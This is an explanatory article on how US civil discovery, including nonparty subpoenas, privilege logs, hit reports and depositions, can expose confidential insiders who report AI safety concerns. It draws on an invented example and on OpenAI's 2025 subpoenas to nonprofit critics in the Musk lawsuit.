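# Can Discovery and Litigation Unmask Insiders Who Raise AI Safety Concerns?

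## How AI insiders raise safety concerns, and what civil discovery is

Current and former employees and contractors of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ("insiders") know things about advanced AI systems that outsiders do not. For example, they may know that a team had a week for safety tests it thought needed a month. Some insiders raise such concerns outside the company, often on the understanding that their names will be kept confidential. In the United States, a civil lawsuit can still reveal their names, even if they are not a party to it.

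Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company and tells a small advocacy group, in messages over a few weeks, that the company cut short its testing of a new model. The group draws on the messages for a public campaign but doesn't reveal the engineer's name. A year later, a former investor sues the company over something else. The company's lawyers suspect that the investor has been funding the company's critics, so they send the group a legally binding demand for its messages about the company, which include the engineer's.

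Something close to this happened in 2025, when OpenAI served such demands on several of its critics during its litigation with Elon Musk. Futurism reported that Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group The Midas Project, said in an interview that OpenAI wanted "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Both accounts can be true, because a demand that serves an ordinary purpose in a lawsuit can also cover a source's name.

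### Why insiders go to outsiders

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signers, including four who still worked there, withheld their names. The signers argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They considered whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

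California's general whistleblower statute shows what they meant. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy draft, describes the statute as protecting employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or within the company. A report that meets such conditions is a protected disclosure. The engineer's report in the example meets neither condition, because cutting the tests short violates nothing if no law sets a minimum for testing, and an advocacy group is neither the government nor the employer. The Institute pointed to a wider standard in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final version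 of the state's draft, cites the 2024 letter and notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger in the public sector, while private companies build most of the large models.

In 2024, OpenAI employees told the press that the company had rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni. Luskin argues in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a law covering breaches of a company's own safety protocols would have protected concerns like these, and that the federal AI whistleblower bill of May 2025 should go further toward covering such breaches.

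The letter was short on specifics, as the journalist Casey Newton pointed out the same day in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). The only specific complaint Newton found in the accompanying *New York Times* story concerned Microsoft's testing of a version of GPT-4, and Microsoft denied it. Newton thought the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, they also help explain why private conversations matter so much here. An insider who is afraid to publish the details may still tell someone they trust, and those conversations leave messages that a litigant can demand.

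### Five routes, and who ends up holding the name

An insider can raise a safety concern with the company, a regulator or legislator, an advocacy group or outside researcher, a journalist, or a lawyer. People often use more than one of these channels.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest public example of an internal reporting process. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, judged it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). When an employee reports to a manager, human resources or the legal department, OpenAI then holds their name and promises to share it only with those who need to know. Staff can instead report anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line, and the compliance team can write back to them. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous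 reporter. It asks contractors to take most concerns that do not involve its employees to their primary employer first, so a second company may also have records that could be sought in discovery. The policy would offer little to the engineer in the example, because it defines personnel as people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it, and only an appendix for the European Union adds former employees.

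OpenAI also tells staff they may go to an outside authority without warning the company, and it names Congress, federal agencies and the California attorney general's hotline. But it lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as an example of misconduct. Under this policy, an employee can freely approach a government office but takes a risk in giving the same confidential information to a reporter or an advocacy group.

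The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous tipster who wants a financial award must act through a lawyer. In the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), its staff promise to protect whistleblowers' identities as far as they can and to refuse public-records requests for them. They also warn that in court or administrative proceedings, the agency may have to produce documents that would reveal a whistleblower's identity. The SEC can act only on securities violations, so it can act on a concern about model testing only if, for example, the company has misled investors about the tests.

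The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, runs two reporting channels. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI provider report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The complaints tool is open to a wider public but requires a name and contact details, so an insider who uses it by mistake creates an identifying record that the whistleblower tool avoids.

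Reports to government can also reach people they were not sent to. US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive after obtaining a copy of a letter that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent to the chair of the SEC. Grassley was sympathetic to the whistleblowers, but every forwarded copy of a report is another file its author does not control.

Advocacy groups and outside researchers seldom have a secure inbox. Their records are ordinary email threads, chat messages and notes of calls. Journalists keep similar files, but their profession has firmer habits about guarding them. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Catherine Herridge, an American investigative reporter, has paid at least $8,800 in fines for refusing to reveal a confidential source. Advocacy groups, journalists, and the lawyers and researchers who receive an insider's account are all intermediaries, outside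 both the company and the government.

Insiders seem to be using intermediaries more often. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke without being publicly named, 16 of them about AI safety. AIWI counts more anonymous cases in one year than named cases in nearly a decade. But AIWI selected the cases itself, and its collection of case studies has only six named whistleblowers for comparison, so the numbers are better evidence that the use of intermediaries is growing than of how fast it is growing.

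Reporting through a lawyer produces the most formal record. Zuckerman Law's *Anonymous Whistleblowing* explains that a lawyer submitting an anonymous SEC tip gives the agency only the lawyer's own contact details, but must first check the client's government-issued identification. The client must also give the lawyer a completed form, signed under penalty of perjury. The lawyer therefore has a record of who the client is, though the agency may not know. A legal right to refuse disclosure protects that record, and other intermediaries may or may not have the same right.

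### Confidential is different from anonymous

Confidentiality means that someone knows a person's name and keeps it secret, while anonymity means that no one knows it. People blur the two in ordinary speech. Many sources that newspapers call anonymous are actually confidential, because the reporter, and perhaps an editor, knows who they are even though readers do not.

A judge can order an intermediary to hand over a source's name if it has the name on file, and a promise to the source is not by itself a defense. No such order is possible if no one ever recorded the name. That may be why the 2024 signers asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process for reaching the company's board, regulators and an independent organization, even though OpenAI had already opened its Integrity Line that April. That hotline, run by the company's own compliance staff, met only part of the request.

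Anonymity has drawbacks, though. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, but an anonymous reporter who adds detail to be believed also narrows the field of people who could have written it. The law firm MoloLamken, in *Can SEC whistleblowers remain anonymous?*, cautions that the government may work out who a tipster is from the information alone. If four people attended a meeting, an exact account of it suggests that one of the four wrote the report. Unmasking therefore includes inference as well as disclosure. OpenAI's European appendix likewise covers information from which someone could deduce the reporter's identity, directly or indirectly, but makes an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, still favor allowing anonymous reports after examining whistleblowers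 in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020.

Exposing a speaker is also different from punishing one. Whistleblower statutes deal mainly with retaliation, which is harm done to a person because of a protected disclosure. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports a recent dispute of this kind, over OpenAI's motive for firing three employees. The employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

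The engineer faces a different problem. The engineer has already left, so the company can't fire them, and its lawyers have only sent a lawful demand to someone else. Exposure can still hurt the engineer, because future employers may be wary and former colleagues may stop talking to them. The engineer also faces legal risk, since OpenAI holds former employees to confidentiality agreements that forbid revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. A court that finds retaliation can order back pay or reinstatement, but it has no comparable remedy once a company has learned someone's name.

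### How discovery reaches people outside the lawsuit

Discovery is the stage of a civil case in which each side can demand documents and testimony before trial. The main provision in federal court is Rule 26, part of *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, and state courts have their own versions. A party may seek anything relevant to a claim or defense in the case, as long as it is not privileged and the demand is proportional. To judge proportionality, a court weighs factors such as the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The material need not be admissible at trial. Scobie and Edwards (2026), in the practitioner guide *Litigation 2026*, say relevance is typically broader in discovery than at trial.

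Discovery is broad because American procedure leaves the parties to find their own evidence, and someone else often holds the decisive evidence. An employee who believes that a company fired her for reporting a safety problem will probably need the company's internal emails to prove it. Narrower discovery would protect some confidential sources, but also employers whose whistleblowers sue them.

A lawyer uses a subpoena to get documents from a nonparty, meaning a person or group that is neither suing nor being sued. *Rule 45. Subpoena* lets an attorney in the case issue and sign one without asking a judge, who gets involved only if somebody objects. The original federal rules of 1937 required a court order before a party could demand documents from a witness at a pretrial deposition. The rulemakers dropped that requirement in 1946, calling it "unnecessary and oppressive on both counsel and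 court", and in 1991 they let attorneys issue subpoenas themselves, partly to make it easier to get documents from nonparties.

A nonparty can object in writing to a subpoena for documents within 14 days of service, or by the date for compliance if that is sooner. It then need not produce the disputed documents unless the party that served the subpoena persuades a judge to order it. Any such order must protect the nonparty from significant expense. The judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and can penalize a lawyer who failed to take reasonable steps to avoid imposing it. A court can hold a nonparty that ignores a subpoena in contempt.

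Privileges and protective orders can also protect a source. A privilege is a legal right to withhold information that a person would otherwise have to produce. The best known covers a client's confidential communications with a lawyer. Whoever claims a privilege must say so and describe the withheld material well enough for the other side to assess the claim. Through a protective order, a judge can, for good cause, forbid a line of inquiry, limit what the recipient must produce, or restrict who sees it and how. An order that lets only the company's outside lawyers read the engineer's messages would help by preserving some confidentiality, but the engineer would lose anonymity because those lawyers would know the name.

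Someone has to ask for these protections, and the rules do not make it easy for the engineer to do so. Rule 45 requires the company to send the other parties in the lawsuit a copy of a subpoena for documents before serving it, but does not require the company to tell the people named in those documents. Rule 26 lets the parties and the person from whom they seek discovery, here the advocacy group, move for a protective order. A judge might well hear the engineer too, if the engineer knew about the subpoena. Otherwise, the engineer's protection depends on whether a small organization, with two weeks to respond and perhaps no lawyer of its own, decides to object.

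## How a document request can identify a confidential source

A company can learn who spoke to an advocacy group without asking for the name, by comparing what it gets in discovery with its own calendars, personnel files and server records. Resisting the request helps, but a group that objects on time and withholds every message still has to explain what it is withholding and why, and those explanations contain clues to the source's identity.

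Suppose that, after the engineer tells the group about the shortened safety tests, the group's campaign report quotes a planning document and describes an argument at the meeting where managers cut the testing time. The company's records show that 90 staff could open the document and that 14 of them attended the meeting (both numbers are invented). By comparing the published report with these records, the company can infer that the source is probably one of those 14 people before its lawyers write a subpoena.

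### From the subpoena to the judge

The company subpoenaed the group because it suspects that the investor suing it has been funding its critics. The group's messages about the company may be relevant to that suspicion, but handing them over would also reveal the engineer's name, whether or not it matters to anyone's claim. According to the committee notes to *Rule 45. Subpoena*, the scope of discovery is the same for a nonparty as for a party. A judge must limit a demand that exceeds that scope even if no one asks, according to the text in EDRM's *Rule 26*. But judges usually learn of a subpoena only once there is a dispute. The group's best argument may be that a narrower demand would be enough, because records of payments from the investor could settle the funding question without any of the engineer's messages.

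Any adult who is not a party can deliver the subpoena, and the company learns nothing new about the source from the delivery. The subpoena must include the text of the rule's protections for recipients, so the group is informed of its rights when it receives the demand. A group that ignores the subpoena risks contempt, though under the committee notes judges should use that penalty very sparingly when a lawyer has overwhelmed a nonparty.

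According to *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*, a guide from the law firm Potter Anderson, the group's written objection, due within 14 days at most, will typically cite privilege, relevance, or the burden and expense of complying. An objection to producing "conversations with former employees" confirms that the group had some, while one that mentions only "confidential sources" reveals less.

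Lawyers for the two sides then usually negotiate over dates, topics and search terms. Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, suggests in her model discovery order that parties consider exchanging "hit reports", which list how many documents each search term finds, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a brief in the copyright litigation against it. A hit report could expose the engineer despite the group's other precautions. Suppose the company proposes the names of the 14 people at the meeting as search terms. If 13 names return nothing and one returns 31 messages, the company can identify the engineer before the group hands over any documents.

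If the talks fail, the company can move to compel production, or the group can move to quash (cancel) the subpoena. Either motion normally goes to the court where the group must comply, which may not be the court hearing the lawsuit. The group then has to show a judge what harm disclosure would do. A sworn statement that the source is applying for a job at a rival laboratory may persuade the judge, but it also gives the company a clue to the source's identity, so the group would do better to ask the judge to read it privately.

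The engineer might even oppose the subpoena without giving a name. During a lawsuit, Mount Hope Church subpoenaed the email provider Riseup for identifying information on seven accounts. One account holder objected under an email address, according to Judge Gould (2012), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The trial court quashed the subpoena.

### What a privilege log gives away

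If the group claims a privilege over the engineer's messages, it will usually support the claim with a privilege log, which lists the documents it is withholding. The federal rules do not strictly require a log, but it remains the main way to meet the duty to describe withheld material, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025). Under the committee notes, anyone who asserts a privilege without disclosing the claim risks losing it.

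A conventional log lists each document's date, author, recipient and subject. In the invented case, the group lists 31 messages, giving the date and time of each and describing the author as "former employee, name withheld". Ten of the 14 people at the meeting still worked for the company on the date of the first message, which leaves four possible authors. Nearly all the messages were sent between one and five in the morning, California time. Three of the four live in California. The fourth is the likely source because he or she has moved to London, where those hours run from nine in the morning to one in the afternoon.

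| Clue | Company record that it matches | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Document quoted in the campaign report | File permissions | 90 |
| Meeting described in the report | Calendar invitation | 14 |
| "Former employee" and the date, from the log | Departure dates | 4 |
| Times of the messages, from the log | Current addresses | 1 |

Together, these individually weak clues reduce 90 people to one. The meeting cuts the field by a factor of about 6.4, the departure dates by 3.5 and the time zone by 4. An outsider with the same log could not identify the source, because the company holds the calendar and the departure dates.

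The result does not prove who the source was. Someone in California may keep odd hours, or a person at the meeting may have described it to a colleague who later left. A wrong guess puts a former employee who wasn't the source under suspicion, and that person may never find out why a reference became less supportive.

If the group had logged the messages as a single category, described as 31 communications with confidential sources about safety testing over three months, the company could not have narrowed its search below 14. The law firm Proskauer advises litigators to bring proposals to the first discovery conference on whether logs will list documents individually or by category and which metadata fields they will include. Amendments that the Supreme Court (2025) sent to Congress took effect that December and require the parties' discovery plan to cover when and how they will make privilege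 claims.

But an advocacy group subpoenaed months later was not at that conference, and the parties probably chose a format to suit their own files. The group can still cite Rule 45, which requires a nonparty to describe what it withholds "without revealing information itself privileged or protected". The company will reply that it cannot assess the group's claim without names and dates, and a judge may agree.

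### Why blacking out the name is not enough

Suppose instead that the judge orders the group to produce the messages but lets it black out the name. The company could then identify the source without the log, because the messages are dated and timed and describe the meeting from the viewpoint of someone who was in the room. Former colleagues may also recognize a turn of phrase. Unless the subpoena specifies a form, the group can produce electronic records as it ordinarily keeps them or in another reasonably usable form. A flat image of the redacted message is safer than the original email file, which can contain the sender's address in hidden fields.

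If the group mistakenly hands over a privileged message that names a source, Rule 45 lets it recall the message. The company's lawyers must then return, sequester or destroy it and stop using it until a judge has ruled on the privilege claim, but any lawyer who has read it will still know the source's name.

OpenAI has itself argued that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. It made the argument in November 2025, while fighting an order to give news organizations 20 million ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details. In its brief, OpenAI noted that AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names in 2006, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them from her queries. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein accepted that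 the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order gave users enough privacy.

That dispute concerned ChatGPT users, not whistleblowers, and the engineer is in a worse position than they were. The news organizations wanted evidence of copying and had no evident reason to identify individual users among millions of conversations. A company facing a damaging story starts with a list of 90 people and may badly want to know which of them was the source.

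### Depositions and trial

The company can also question the group's staff at a deposition, a session of sworn testimony before trial, usually without a judge present. A witness can decline to name a source on grounds of privilege, but has to do so consistently to protect the source. If the lawyer reads out the 14 names and the witness says "no" to 13 but refuses to answer about the remaining one, the refusal identifies the engineer. Once the company has narrowed the list to four people, it could also subpoena them and ask each one whether they were the source, provided their testimony bears on the lawsuit.

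A message that becomes a trial exhibit is normally public. The engineer might also have to testify, although a trial subpoena generally reaches only people within 100 miles of the courthouse or, in some circumstances, elsewhere in the same state. A rules report to the Judicial Conference (2026), the federal courts' policymaking body, recommended amendments that would let a court that permits remote trial testimony require it from a witness anywhere in the country. The amendments are not in force. They would normally give witnesses 14 days' notice before they testify, but would not require notice to people named in subpoenaed documents.

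### What a protective order can do, and where it fails

A protective order can prevent much of this if the group asks for one early enough. Its terms depend on what the lawyers propose and the judge accepts. The civil rules committee dropped a proposal on protective order templates from its agenda in 2026, according to the same report to the Judicial Conference.

An order can let the group redact dates, times, job titles and the account of the meeting as well as the engineer's name. That protects the engineer but may leave the company with a fair argument that the rest is useless as evidence. An "attorneys' eyes only" order instead lets the company's lawyers, but not the company, read the full text. A judge can also read the messages privately and decide whether the company needs them. This is safest for the engineer, since the company sees nothing unless the judge rules in its favor, but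 it takes up the court's time and leaves the company's lawyers arguing about documents they have not read.

Courts can strictly limit access to material disclosed in discovery. In the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). That arrangement protected a company's secrets, and a group could ask for similar protection for a source's identity.

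The protection an attorneys' eyes only order gives a source depends partly on which attorneys can see the material. Some orders admit named in-house lawyers because the outside lawyers need someone at the company to instruct them. If the same in-house lawyer also enforces the company's confidentiality agreements, that person must ignore what they learned from the material, and a breach would be hard to prove. Outside lawyers can also give the source away accidentally. If they ask the company for the attendance list of a particular meeting, the company learns which meeting the messages describe.

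It can therefore be better to keep irrelevant messages out of the production. OpenAI's brief relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision about thousands of wiretapped conversations. The federal appeals court in New York held that a protective order did not sufficiently protect the people on those calls, because the trial judge had not first limited disclosure to relevant conversations. If the engineer's messages have nothing to do with the investor, the group can make the same argument.

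### How evidence moves into another lawsuit

A court can also order that evidence from one lawsuit be disclosed outside it. Magistrate Judge Wang issued two such orders in 2026, in the copyright litigation that newspapers and authors had brought against OpenAI. The plaintiffs wanted material from senior executives as evidence of OpenAI's commercial motives, and neither order was about whistleblowers.

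In its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI produced a journal that its president, Greg Brockman, had kept. The copyright plaintiffs learned of the journal from newly unsealed filings in that case, according to Susman Godfrey's *Motion for Greg Brockman's Diary* (2026), their lawyers' letter asking Wang for the relevant portions. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rips Bid For Exec's Personal Journal In IP Litigation* that OpenAI called the demand a "severe invasion of privacy". In March Wang ordered the company to hand over portions of the journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

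In May Wang ordered OpenAI to give the same plaintiffs deposition transcripts from the Musk case. The witnesses were Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and a corporate representative of OpenAI, according to *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026) reports Wang's reasoning that the testimony was relevant to OpenAI's commercialization and that the plaintiffs could use it to show witnesses contradicting themselves.

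OpenAI argued that the order did not cover the exhibits, the documents used to question the witnesses. Wang gave OpenAI until five o'clock the next day to produce them or face sanctions of $100 a day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026). The exhibits pose the greatest risk to a confidential source. If a lawyer shows the engineer's message to a member of the group's staff at a deposition, the message becomes an exhibit and can be produced with the transcript in another lawsuit that the group does not know about.

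Courts do not automatically let litigants reuse evidence from another case. In February 2025 a California magistrate judge refused OpenAI's request for evidence from the authors' lawsuit against Meta, finding the "broad swath of information" out of proportion to OpenAI's needs, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025). The copyright plaintiffs had more success by asking for one journal and a narrowed list of transcripts. Unsealing makes such specific requests much easier, because a litigant can hardly ask by name for a document it does not know about.

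The source may have no chance to be heard in the second lawsuit either. OpenAI's brief cites a 1987 appeals decision that puts much of the duty to protect outsiders on the trial judge, because the people disclosure may harm are usually absent.

### Why a small group may simply comply

Exporting an inbox takes an afternoon, but protecting the engineer means reading every message, choosing what to withhold, writing the log, negotiating and perhaps going to court. Suppose 6,000 messages mention the company, and a lawyer charging $400 an hour reads 60 of them an hour. The reading alone would cost $40,000. These numbers are also invented, but they are not far from a real figure.

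Legal Voice, an advocacy group in Washington State, took part in making state rules on dispensing emergency contraception. Pharmacists who challenged the rules in court subpoenaed its communications with the state and with other advocacy groups. Legal Voice put the cost of complying at $20,000, and the trial court refused to order reimbursement, according to Willamette Law Online (2013). On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held in *Legal Voice v. Stormans, Inc* (2013) that a court must make the party seeking the documents bear a nonparty's compliance costs if they are significant. In *Stormans Incorporated et al v. Selecky et al* (2015), more than a year after the appeal, the trial court (the US District Court for the Western District of Washington) awarded Legal Voice its production costs and its legal fees for the appeal.

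A group that produces documents before a court orders it to may not be reimbursed for its costs. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, cites federal decisions from Virginia and North Carolina that denied nonparties reimbursement for this reason. Under that approach, a group that complies early because it can't afford to hold out for an order loses the chance to recover its costs.

The cost-shifting rule covers a nonparty's cost of complying with a subpoena. To recover the cost of fighting one, the nonparty generally has to show that the lawyer who served it neglected the duty to avoid an undue burden. The trial court awarded the email provider Riseup its fees on that ground after finding that the church had "shifted its justification for the subpoena multiple times", but the Ninth Circuit reversed the award.

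The company may also argue that a group campaigning against it has an interest in the case. Courts can make such a nonparty bear some or all of its own costs, according to Troutman's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?*. An interest in the outcome doesn't always prevent recovery, since Legal Voice had prompted the regulations in dispute and still recovered its costs. But the group in the example would have to start paying a lawyer without knowing how a judge would rule.

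## OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics in the Musk lawsuit

Between August and October 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. None of the nine requests to Encode that OpenAI later published mentions former employees. But OpenAI asked for every document about its governance, which covers most of what an insider is likely to have told a group that investigates the company. No confidential source is publicly known to have been unmasked.

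### The lawsuit and the seven groups

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court in California, arguing that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. In February 2025 he offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion. OpenAI countersued on April 9 (OpenAI, 2025). *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company accused Musk of using bad-faith tactics to slow its business down. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August that Musk must face OpenAI's claims, according to Malay Mail (2025).

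Several nonprofits were also campaigning against the restructuring. They wanted to influence the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who still had to decide whether to allow it.

In early August, OpenAI served Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that one subpoena was for the group and one for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he sat down to dinner. On August 19, a process server knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. Johnston was in California, and *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge, reports that he received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the group. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, received a personal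 subpoena in August, and the institute received one on October 2. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

Encode had filed an amicus brief, a submission by someone who is not a party to a lawsuit but wants to advise the court, supporting some of Musk's arguments. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no such brief, according to Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI. Page found that all four groups had campaigned against the restructuring, and that this was what they had in common. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his analysis.

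### What OpenAI asked for

On October 10, after Calvin described the subpoena in a widely read thread on X, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the list of requests so that people could judge the subpoena for themselves. The list, transcribed by thezvi, has nine items. Several include the phrase "You or ENCODE", which suggests that they come from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally. In the table, "Musk" includes his companies and people acting for him.

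| No. | What OpenAI asked for | Would it cover a former employee's message to Encode? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything on Musk's involvement in forming Encode | Only if it discussed that |
| 2 | Anything on coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Only if it discussed that |
| 3 | Communications with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Arguably, if the sender now worked for one of them |
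| 4 | Anything on actual or possible funding from Musk | Only if it discussed that |
| 5 | Documents sufficient to show every funder, with amounts and dates | No, but it would identify a former employee who had donated |
| 6 | All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any change to it | Yes, if it touched on those subjects |
| 7 | All documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | Yes, if it discussed the bill |
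| 8 | Anything on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Only if it discussed that |
| 9 | All documents and communications about Musk's bid or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes, if it discussed a bid |

Requests 6 and 7 pose the greatest risk to a source. Request 6 does not mention Musk. Requests 2 and 3 already covered his coordination with Encode over OpenAI and his messages to it, so request 6 mostly added material in which he played no visible part. OpenAI's best answer is probably that a secret backer might work through someone Encode did not know was connected to Musk. A search for Musk's name would then miss the link, which might appear only in the wider correspondence. That could justify some questions beyond Musk's own messages, but OpenAI could test the theory with records of large donations, without exposing everyone who had discussed its structure with Encode.

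Request 7 concerned SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency that also protects whistleblowers. OpenAI asked for everything about the bill, "including" any coordination with Musk, so the request also covered material that had nothing to do with him. Current and former employees had an obvious interest in such a bill. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noted that some of the messages OpenAI was demanding involved former OpenAI employees.

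Kwon replied that "all documents" is standard language and that lawyers negotiate over what a recipient will actually produce. Litigants do often ask for more than they expect to get. But request 6 would have had no connection to Musk even without the word "all". OpenAI's lawyers also used narrower wording in request 5, which asked for "documents sufficient to show", meaning enough records to establish a fact. A single list of donors might satisfy that request. A small group without a lawyer also may not realize that the wording is an opening position.

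Kwon also published Johnston's subpoena. According to thezvi, it was mostly similar to Calvin's and included demands for all of The Midas Project's funding sources and for all documents about OpenAI's governance or possible investment in the company by for-profit firms. It did not mention SB 53. Other recipients described equally broad demands. The San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, Judith Bell, told Field that OpenAI wanted everything the foundation had on the company's structure and governance. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to look for documents on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501, the second of which might have blocked the restructuring.

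### How Calvin and Johnston described the requests

Calvin wrote that OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The published requests mention none of these groups, but they cover any messages with them about OpenAI's governance or SB 53, so Calvin was right about the effect. He also described request 7 as a demand for all his private communications on SB 53, which is close to the text.

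Johnston wrote in October that OpenAI had asked for what was, "practically speaking", a list of everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees. *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* (Landymore) reports a later interview in which he dropped "practically speaking". Someone who read only the interview could conclude that OpenAI had singled out former employees, but neither the published requests to Calvin nor thezvi's summary of Johnston's subpoena supports that.

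The distinction would have made little practical difference to a source, because a group that complied in full would have handed over the messages themselves, which reveal more than a list of names. It could matter more in court. If OpenAI had demanded the names of former employees, a judge would have had an obvious reason to ask why. A demand for governance documents looks like ordinary litigation, so a judge may not realize that it could expose confidential sources unless the recipient explains this.

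Calvin's public objection implied that he had exchanged messages with former OpenAI employees. But he named no one, and since his group lobbied on AI whistleblower protections, OpenAI could probably have guessed that such messages existed.

### Why "The OpenAI Files" was exposed

The Midas Project had more to protect than most of the recipients. On June 18, 2025, two months before the process server came to Johnston's door, it published "The OpenAI Files" with another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project. Fortune (2025) described the 50-page report as a collection of concerns about OpenAI's governance, the integrity of its leaders and its internal culture. The report has hundreds of sources, according to the press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The source material also included confidential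 conversations with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company, according to Field.

The report was about OpenAI's governance, so demanding all documents on that subject came close to demanding the report's entire research file. A request limited to Musk would have left out any confidential conversation unrelated to him. The Midas Project was also essentially one person, Johnston, and OpenAI subpoenaed both Johnston and the organization, so moving a sensitive exchange from the group's email to Johnston's own phone would not have shielded it from the subpoenas.

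The group had also organized an open letter, which drew more than 10,000 signatures, asking OpenAI for transparency about the restructuring. The group's communications about the letter contained private information about people who had signed it.

The report's website had already stated, in a passage that Filonov quotes, that the two groups had received no money, editorial guidance or other support from Musk, xAI, Meta or any other OpenAI competitor. OpenAI did not have to believe this, but it could have checked by asking for records of payments. The Midas Project would not have had many. Johnston said that the group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year.

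The Tech Oversight Project had not reported receiving a subpoena by October 20. This counts against the idea that OpenAI was trying to identify the report's sources, since it would then have had good reason to approach both publishers. OpenAI may have thought Johnston held the interviews, or the sources may not have been its main concern.

### OpenAI's reasons, and how well they hold up

OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, one of the richest people in the world, who had also tried to buy it. A second Fortune article (2025) reported that, according to an August 2025 court filing, Musk had asked Zuckerberg to help finance the bid, which explains why the requests mention Meta. OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk of harassing it. If Musk had secretly funded campaigns against the company, the nonprofits might have had evidence of it, and that evidence might have supported the harassment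 claim.

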